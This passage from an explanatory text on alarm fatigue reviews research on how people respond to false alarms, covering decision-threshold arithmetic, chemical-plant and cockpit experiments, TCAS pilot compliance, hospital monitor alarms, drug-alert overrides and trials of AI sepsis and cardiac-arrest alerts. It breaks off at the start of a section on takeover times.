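Urgent alerts therefore often come at bad moments. In the scanner experiment, people were about three times as likely to respond wrongly to a warning that came in the middle of another task as when they had nothing else to do. The driver who is reading e-mail can abandon it without harm, but also has to resume driving, which they may have stopped doing twenty minutes ago. The road has changed since then, and the driver has perhaps ten seconds to work out what is happening.

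## Deciding whether to believe an alert

Someone who has noticed an alert and turned to it still has to decide whether to act on it. The better choice depends on how likely the alert is to be true, and on how much harm would come from wasting effort on a false alarm or from missing a real problem.

### When it pays to respond

Suppose that responding to a false alarm costs *C*, and that ignoring a real event costs *L* more than responding to it would have. Let *p* be the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Someone who responds to every alert wastes *C* on each false one, which averages (1 − *p*) × *C* per alert. Someone who ignores every alert loses *L* on each true one, which averages *p* × *L*. Responding is cheaper when

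(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If ignoring a real event and responding to a false alert are equally harmful, responding is worthwhile only when more than 50% of alerts are true. If ignoring a real event is 100 times as harmful, the cutoff falls to 1/101, or about 1%.

Suppose 10 out of 100 alerts are true. If responding to a false alert and missing a real event each cause one unit of loss, responding to every alert causes 90 units and ignoring them all causes 10, so ignoring them is sensible. If a missed event instead causes 100 units, responding to every alert still causes 90, but ignoring them all causes 1,000. A factory worker may therefore be right to ignore a light that wrongly flags good products, while a driver who ignores takeover requests that are just as often false risks a crash to avoid a few seconds' interruption to e-mail.

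The calculation changes if the person can check whether an alert is true. A check that costs *K* and is always right is better than responding without checking when *K* is less than (1 − *p*) × *C*, and better than ignoring the alert when *K* is less than *p* × *L*. If responding to a false alert is as bad as ignoring a true one, checking is most valuable when half of the alerts are true, and it is as valuable when 10% are true as when 90% are.

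### All or nothing, or something in between

Manzey and colleagues compared people's actual decisions with this kind of reasoning in four experiments with 256 participants. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system inspected containers of finished product. A red light signalled a faulty container and a green light signalled a good one. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. Each correct decision about a container earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so the cutoff was 50%.

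In all five groups, the alarm system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, from 5% to 81%, so that alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback, then saw the exact figures for their system.

In the first experiment, 56 people could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. The response rate jumped between the 50% and 70% groups, just above the cutoff.

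In the groups with less reliable alarms, the averages look like probability matching, which means responding to roughly the same share of alerts as are true. In 1995, the psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues described this habit in a study of alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people matched, and only about a tenth responded to all of the alarms or none. If 30% of alarms are true and nobody can tell which, matching leads to more mistakes than ignoring them all. Ignoring them all is right 70% of the time, while responding to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

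Manzey and colleagues found less matching among individuals than the averages suggested. Most participants, 35 of the 56, had settled on responding to at least 90% of alarms or ignoring at least 90%. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 people ignored nearly all of them, three responded to nearly all, and 16 did something in between. Even these last 16 mostly responded more often than matching would predict, answering 20% of alarms when 10% were true and 66% when 50% were true. The average of 16% therefore combined people who had given up on the alarms with people who still answered about one in five.

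Ignoring the alarms also left more time for arithmetic, and the groups with mostly false alarms completed more orders. False alarms can lead people to ignore true ones as well, which is known as the cry-wolf effect, but here ignoring alarms was the strategy that earned the most points. Manzey and colleagues point out that the same strategy would be unsafe where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in a power plant or an aircraft. They recommend giving operators there a binding rule to respond to every alarm.

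### What a check changes

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could press a button to see an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 people whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block. Most people checked instead, so those with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions. They chose correctly on 98% of alarms when 10% were true, compared with 82% when 70% were true and 87% when 90% were true.

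People checked unreliable alarms more than the points justified. When 10% of alarms were true, ignoring one earned 1.6 points on average and checking it earned two, only 0.4 more. In the eight seconds a check took, they could have earned a little over one point from arithmetic at the pace they kept up in the first experiment. Checking gained just as little when 90% of alarms were true, but participants then usually accepted the alarm without checking. They seem to have minded missing a faulty container more than reworking a good one, although the penalties were the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses seem worse, or that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for following a system than for ignoring it.

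The third experiment made checking slower, and the fourth gave people more to do. The table shows the most common response to alarms in each experiment:

| Experiment | Participants | Check | 10% of alarms true | 70% of alarms true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignore | Respond |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with a third task added | Ignore | Respond |

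Nearly doubling the time a check took reduced checking only slightly, and just three of the 60 participants in that experiment ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task, in which people opened and closed valves to replace coolant, reduced checking much more. People went back to ignoring most alarms when 10% were true and obeying most without checking when 70% were. They still checked most often when 30% or 50% of alarms were true, which is when checking is more useful.

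Participants in these experiments were much more willing to check than the Chrome users who almost never opened a warning's help text. The plant's operators earned points for correct decisions, and their check took a few seconds and was always right. Few real alarms come with a check that reliable. Responding took only a click in the simulation but can take a lot of work with a real alarm, so people elsewhere may comply less. Workload probably has the same effect outside the simulation, since a reviewer with a long queue has the same reason to stop checking as someone with three tasks on one screen.

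### Whether false alarms also damage reliance

If compliance and reliance are as separate as Meyer's distinction implies, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. The first plant experiment fits this prediction well. In the three groups whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time, everyone left nearly all green lights alone, whether 50% or 90% of their alarms were false.

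Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a less tidy pattern. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the trials. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials but made opposite mistakes:

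| Aid | Failures caught | False alarms in harmless trials | Time to respond to a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1.69 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded immediately when it sounded. False alarms made students respond more slowly than students who had no aid, who took 0.91 seconds to respond to a failure they had found themselves.

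Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students kept the target centred early in each trial, before any failure or alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge, although they had no reason to because their aid never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

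Each group had only about eight people. The false-alarm-prone aid also sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so the noise alone may have disrupted tracking. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest another. False alarms could do more than misses to convince people that the whole system is unreliable, because a false alarm is obvious at once, while a miss may go unnoticed.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested that suggestion by making false alarms and misses equally visible. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red or green cue appeared before each image, and students received feedback after every answer. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on these cues if 95% of the red cues were also right, but not at all if only 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green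 cues did not affect compliance with the red ones. False alarms therefore damaged reliance even when they were no easier to notice than misses. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) report the same asymmetry in response times, but not in people's ratings of their own confidence. They conclude that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

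People may also be quicker to doubt silence because they fear missing something. In Wiczorek and Meyer, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students did a similar task and could look at an image again for a small penalty. The researchers told some that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. When the cues were prone to false alarms, the cancer group often looked again after both kinds of cue, while the tissue group looked again much less often. What the students were told made no such difference with the other two sets of cues, so fear of a miss is at best part of the explanation.

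Designers often lower an alert threshold so that people can safely stop watching, but these results suggest that the extra false alarms may make people watch more closely. The outcome probably depends on how many false alarms there are. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold in their cockpit simulation, the student pilots complied less with the alerts but did better at the tracking task that represented flying. Their low-threshold system wrongly flagged just under half of the harmless aircraft, whereas the aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment sounded in 80% of harmless trials.

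### Controllers who act before the alert

Most of this evidence comes from students who had used a system for an hour or two. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) studied professionals at work. It examined 495 real alerts warning air traffic controllers of a possible collision, along with the aircraft's tracks and what the controllers did. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

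Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But they found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they had already seen the conflict developing. The researchers concluded that there was no cry-wolf effect and that the alerting algorithm did not need major changes.

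The result makes sense in light of the plant experiments. Controllers can check every alert on a radar display. More than half of the alerts were true, and missing a collision is so much worse than looking needlessly at two aircraft that the cutoff for responding is far below 55%. The same false alarm rate could do more damage in jobs where people cannot see the problem for themselves. Even the controllers relied on the system more and complied with it less when conflicts were harder to picture. Wickens and colleagues also accept that false alarms cause cry-wolf behaviour in other fields, including health care.

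### Pilots and collision-avoidance commands

Airline pilots work under the kind of binding rule that Manzey and colleagues recommend. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If one comes dangerously close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". The usual procedure is for pilots to follow every advisory, however likely it is to be a false alarm.

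*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines whether pilots follow TCAS resolution advisories (RAs), using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. *What's going on up there?*, an article by Drozdowski and Michalski about the research, reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Pilots' responses were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third were still wrong.

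The lower figure is partly due to strict scoring. International guidance gives pilots five seconds to start responding. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who follows the guidance exactly will still be slightly short of that rate at eight seconds. An aircraft that is climbing when told to descend needs even longer. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change direction. They still concluded that pilots had failed to follow a substantial number of advisories correctly. Pilots often responded incorrectly to commands to climb or descend, however long the commands lasted. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, business and military pilots. The vertical distance between the aircraft increased when pilots followed the command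 and decreased when they didn't.

Radar can't show why a pilot ignored an advisory. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The main reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. These pilots had in effect checked the alert by looking out of the window, which is much less reliable than the check in the chemical plant because a pilot may spot the wrong aircraft or misjudge where it is heading.

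Some commands may also seem unnecessary. According to FlightGlobal, about 64% of the advisories told pilots to level off. These advisories typically occur when an aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying at the next level. A pilot who was about to level off anyway could easily take the command for a false alarm.

Compliance rates also depend on how compliance is defined. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes simulator experiments in which airline pilots flew into Dallas–Fort Worth in busy traffic, with instructions to use their best judgement. They complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of the time that an advisory was active, so many of the failures must have been brief. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant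 effect. The *TCAS RA Survey* summary reports that pilots tend to react better in real situations if their training includes unexpected advisories.

### Alerts graded by likelihood

A system can give people more information by indicating how likely a problem is. Researchers call such signals likelihood alerts. A simple version has three levels, such as red for a probable conflict, amber for a possible one and no signal otherwise. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that these alerts improve decisions considerably when people have no other way to check whether the problem is real.

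Likelihood alerts have had mixed results when people also have another task. Wickens and Colcombe describe a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which these alerts helped people respond better when the other task was difficult. Their own first experiment found nearly the reverse. A three-level alert sped up student pilots' responses to conflicts when the tracking task was easy, but slowed them when it was hard. Overall, the third level made no difference.

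The error rates in that experiment suggest one reason. These are the shares of cases at each level that were real conflicts:

| Signal | Two-level system | Three-level system |
|---|---|---|
| Full alert | 78% | 81% |
| Middle level | – | 48% |
| No alert | 29% | 28% |

The third level made the full alert only slightly more trustworthy and did not make silence safer. It mainly created a new group of cases that were about as likely to be false as true, which the pilots had to judge for themselves.

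Whether a grade can help also depends on the cutoff for responding. If a miss and a needless response are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50%, so a person should respond to an alert with an 81% chance of being true and ignore one with a 20% chance. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, the cutoff is about 1%, and a person should respond to both. The grade can then only help people decide which alert to deal with first.

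### Alerts that point to the wrong place

An alert can also be wrong about where or what the problem is. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They tested 112 airport security screeners and included 99 in the analysis. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in realistic X-ray images of cabin baggage. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that might be a bomb. It caught 75% of the bombs, and 60% of its frames were correct.

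All screeners saw the same number of wrong frames from the detector, but Huegli and colleagues varied where these appeared. One group saw them only on bags that contained nothing forbidden. Another saw them only on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, an error known as a miscue. A third group saw both kinds. The screeners missed more knives when the detector produced miscues. The researchers had expected this, because a frame draws attention away from the rest of the image and knives are harder to find than guns.

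A screener who correctly decides that the framed object is harmless may still clear a bag that contains a weapon. In earlier research that Huegli and colleagues cite, students searching simpler X-ray images missed most of the targets when the system marked the wrong spot. The same could happen with an AI system that explains its alerts in words. If it flags a nonexistent fault in computer code, the reviewer may be less likely to find a real one ten lines further down. For baggage, Huegli and colleagues suggest sending every bag that triggers an alarm straight to a second inspection, or giving screeners clear instructions for handling these alarms.

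### How trust grows and recovers

Trust in an alert system changes as people use it. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang followed 41 students through 100 short trials of controlling a simulated drone and looking for people in photographs. The students' automated aid was right 70% of the time when it gave an alert and 84% of the time when it reported that all was safe. Nobody told the students these figures, but they received feedback after every trial.

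Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alerts the students acted on without checking the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. The share of "safe" reports they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%. They got better at steering and no worse at finding people, so the extra trust saved them effort without harming their results.

Students again split into two groups that the averages did not show. By the end, about 15 students were accepting at least 90% of alerts unchecked, up from four at the start, while a similar number accepted almost none unchecked. The second group did not necessarily distrust the aid, since some may have preferred to look at the photographs every time.

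In this experiment, trust grew from a cautious start even though the aid's reliability stayed the same. Regaining lost trust is likely to be harder, because someone who ignores alerts may never find out that the alerts have improved. Students in the drone experiment learned the right answer after every trial, whatever they did, but a person who dismisses a real alert at work may learn of the mistake only if something goes visibly wrong.

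A long record of false alarms also takes time to outweigh. Suppose 10% of a detector's first 1,000 alerts were true, and an upgrade then raises the share to 50%. After another 100 alerts, 150 of the 1,100 have been true, so a person who judges by the whole record would estimate that about 14% of alerts are true. Someone who knew the date of the upgrade and the results since would estimate 50%.

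## Alerts in hospitals

Nurses in intensive care answer alerts all day. A monitor beside each bed tracks the patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the heart rhythm changes. In 2010, the press widely reported the death of a patient at a prestigious US hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms and a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms.

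Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The term describes hospital staff responding less after too many alarms, because they get used to them, distrust alarms that usually prove false, or lack the time to respond. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

### A month of monitor alarms

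Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would hear one about every four minutes. Spending a minute on each would take just over three hours of the shift.

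Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm problems against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false, compared with two thirds of those for a stopped heart and 97% of those for one kind of slow heartbeat.

One patient produced 5,725 of the checked alarms, or 45%. Most of the electrodes picked up only a weak signal from that patient's heartbeat, and the software missed beats it could have picked up from the chest electrode. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

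Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 502 were true. One patient had 334 of these, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. By the cutoff in the previous section, answering all 3,861 alarms makes sense if missing a real emergency is more than about 320 times as bad as a needless trip to the bedside. It surely is, but a nurse can't answer a new alarm while busy with another.

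Some of the alarms came from settings that nobody had changed. One patient had a lasting irregular heart rhythm and a rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130, and averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 would have stopped many of them. Nurses in these units did change the heart-rate limits for about half of the patients who had heart-rate alarms, but usually by only a few beats a minute, and the alarms did not become less frequent.

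Hospitals are now using wearable sensors to extend continuous monitoring to ordinary wards. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of these sensors' alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

### How quickly nurses respond

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) examines whether earlier alarms slow the response to later ones. The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm actionable if it led staff, or should have led them, to treat the patient or consult a colleague at the bedside. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on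 an ordinary ward. Many non-actionable alarms were still accurate, since about three quarters of the intensive care alarms described the patient's condition correctly.

The researchers measured how long it took a nurse outside the room to come in, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the response time from their statistical model, along with the times by which nurses had actually responded to half and to three quarters of the alarms:

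| Unit | Earlier non-actionable alarms | Modelled response (minutes) | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

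The modelled times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The last row shows that after 80 or more non-actionable alarms, ward nurses answered half of the critical alarms as promptly as before, but a quarter went unanswered for almost an hour. That row is based on 58 alarms, which may have come from only a few patients.

The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, so it can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delays. A nurse may respond slowly because another patient needs help, or may reasonably wait because they know a particular baby keeps kicking a sensor loose.

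A larger study by the same team suggests that nurses do use this kind of knowledge. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the study covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) gives an average of about a minute for critical alarms. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster if an earlier alarm had needed action, if they had only one patient, or if they were early in their shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also among the fastest, perhaps because they had not yet learned which alarms they could usually ignore.

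The slow responses put no patient in danger, and one of the researchers told HealthDay that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. But 50 actionable alarms are too few to show how often that judgement fails. If nurses misjudged one in 30 of these alarms, the chance of finding no mistakes among 50 would still be nearly one in five.

### What an override means

Electronic patient records give doctors a different kind of alert. The software may warn that a drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it, or remind the doctor that a vaccination is due. Dismissing an alert and carrying on is called an override. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites published override rates of 49% to 96%.

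A high override rate doesn't prove that the alerts have failed, because overriding an alert can be the right decision. Suppose 10 of 100 drug alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who heeds those 10 and overrides the other 90 has made no mistakes, and has an override rate of 90%. Another doctor who overrides 90 alerts, including all 10 that matter, has the same rate and may have harmed 10 patients. A low rate can also be bad, if doctors give up useful drugs because of unimportant warnings. Someone has to review the patients' records to tell these cases apart. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are frequently justified, but some have led to serious harm and even death.

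Some overrides only postpone a decision. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason. One mentioned an alert about updating a patient's resuscitation status. The record may log this as an override even if the doctor deals with the matter an hour later.

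Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians override alerts. Their data came from primary care, not hospitals, and covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The researchers compared two explanations. If clinicians were overloaded, those who received more alerts, and more uninformative ones, should accept a smaller share. If they were habituated, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline. The data fitted overload better. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, which were reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same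 patient that year. Clinicians with more patients or more visits did not accept fewer reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no steady decline. However, in an earlier study that the researchers cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. A clinician who overrides a repeat may have settled the question the first time, for instance because the patient refused the vaccine. Removing those alerts would raise the acceptance rate without changing anyone's treatment. Any benefit would have to come from clinicians paying more attention to the alerts that remain, which this study did not test.

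### AI that predicts sepsis

Hospitals use AI to warn staff before a patient becomes seriously ill. Many of these systems look for signs of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for those of other illnesses.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients and found it caught only about a third of those who developed sepsis. Later tests elsewhere were also disappointing. Researchers often judge such models by the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic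 had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies and found 0.65.

Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which don't show precisely enough whether or when sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

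Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the old version at all four. The table shows the results at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, counting each visit once:

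| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | False alarm rate | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The model distinguished patients with sepsis from other patients most accurately at MetroHealth, where its false alarm rate was a third of Oregon's. But sepsis was so much rarer at MetroHealth that a smaller share of the model's alerts were correct.

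The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a hospital that alerted staff to every high score would face many more false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce their number but not make them more accurate. The alerts could still be useful, because in correctly flagged patients they typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

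By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues measured how well the new version predicts sepsis and say its effect on deaths still needs research.

### Prompt answers and patients' survival

Researchers have studied patients' outcomes with another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals. A clinician who opens a TREWS alert can see the reasons for it and record whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Over two years, the system flagged 82% of patients with sepsis, and about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of alerts, and on 73% within three hours. Patients with sepsis typically got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within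 three hours than if clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it in that time.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a related analysis of 6,877 patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly were also less likely to die. These patients probably differed from the others to begin with (confounding), so the result does not show that prompt confirmation saved them.

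Suppose an alert has no effect on anyone. One hundred patients have obvious sepsis, and 10% of them die. Another hundred have unusual symptoms, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the unusual ones. Of the 120 patients with a prompt confirmation, 16 die (13%), compared with 14 of the other 80 (17.5%). Prompt confirmation seems to save lives, but the death rates differ only because a larger share of the promptly confirmed patients had obvious sepsis.

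Clinicians who used TREWS behaved much like this. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if it came in the evening or at night, or if the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

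A Korean trial of AI alerts about cardiac arrest has the same confounding problem. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 patients triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 48% of them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in that group as among the rest (1.06% against 2.07%). Patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond would also raise the rate among the rest, unless the researchers excluded them.

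### Comparing hospitals with and without alerts

It is fairer to compare patients in hospitals or wards that use the alerts with patients in those that don't, regardless of how staff respond to the alerts. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* takes this approach with 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals, which introduced DeepCARS at different times. The system uses four routine vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. After its introduction, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent and deaths in hospital 15% less frequent. But the starting dates weren't assigned at random, so other improvements in care around the same time could explain some of the difference.

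Randomisation deals with that problem. *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the design of the SCREEN trial, in which a computer checked patients for sepsis on 45 wards in five hospitals. At first, no staff could see the alerts. Every two months, staff on five more wards, in random order, began to see them. This let the researchers compare patients who triggered a visible alert with similar patients who triggered a hidden one. Fewer patients died in hospital when staff could see the alerts. SCREEN used a simple scoring rule instead of AI, but the CONCERN trial in the United States tested a machine-learning score based on how nurses record their observations. It randomised hospital units and also found fewer deaths.

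Two smaller randomised trials in the systematic review mainly measured how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics. In one, which included 598 patients in an emergency department, an alert cut the median wait from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The software flagged the patient's record and also notified a pharmacist, so a second person could act if the doctor didn't. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but shortened the median wait only from 50 to 46 minutes. Staff there already gave antibiotics quickly, which left little room for improvement.

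The best evidence now favours some of these systems, but it applies to the software, staff and procedures together. The same alert may achieve nothing in a hospital where nobody has time to answer it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a randomised trial of AI alerts at several Korean hospitals. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, the system's developer.

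### Removing alarms safely

Hospitals can also try to improve responses by removing alarms that nobody needs. Drew and colleagues found several candidates for removal. In one month, a cardiac unit had 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. Doctors regard the change as a sign of this only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would have removed those alarms and delayed the rest by a minute. The hospital had also chosen to sound an alarm for a heart rhythm that needs no treatment, although the manufacturer's settings would have shown only a text message. That alarm sounded 4,361 times, never accompanying a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

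It can be hard to decide which alarms are unnecessary. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that the most frequent alarms were low-priority ones about babies' oxygen levels that stopped by themselves. The monitor's log did not show whether a baby had recovered unaided, in which case removing the alarm would be harmless, or a nurse had turned up the oxygen, in which case removing it could be dangerous.

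Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on a cardiac ward by 89% after changing the alarm settings, and reported no harm to patients from missed events. For drug alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes ranking them by severity, asking doctors to justify serious overrides, and using machine learning to suppress alerts. Studies at single hospitals have shown that these methods are feasible.

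If one ward reports no added harm after making its monitors quieter, that is weak evidence of safety, because serious events are rare. In the San Francisco units, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. If quieter monitors raised that number by a fifth, there would be three or four more arrests, which is within normal month-to-month variation. To detect such an increase reliably, the hospital would need more than 11,000 patients before the change and as many after it, or about two years of data for each period.

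## How long people take to resume control

A nurse can often leave a monitor alarm for several minutes without harming anyone, but a driver who receives a takeover request has only seconds, because the car keeps moving towards a situation its automation can't handle. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches that situation. The takeover time is how long the driver takes to deliberately steer, brake or press a button. It is counted from the request or, if there is none, from the event that makes a takeover necessary.

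### A takeover experiment

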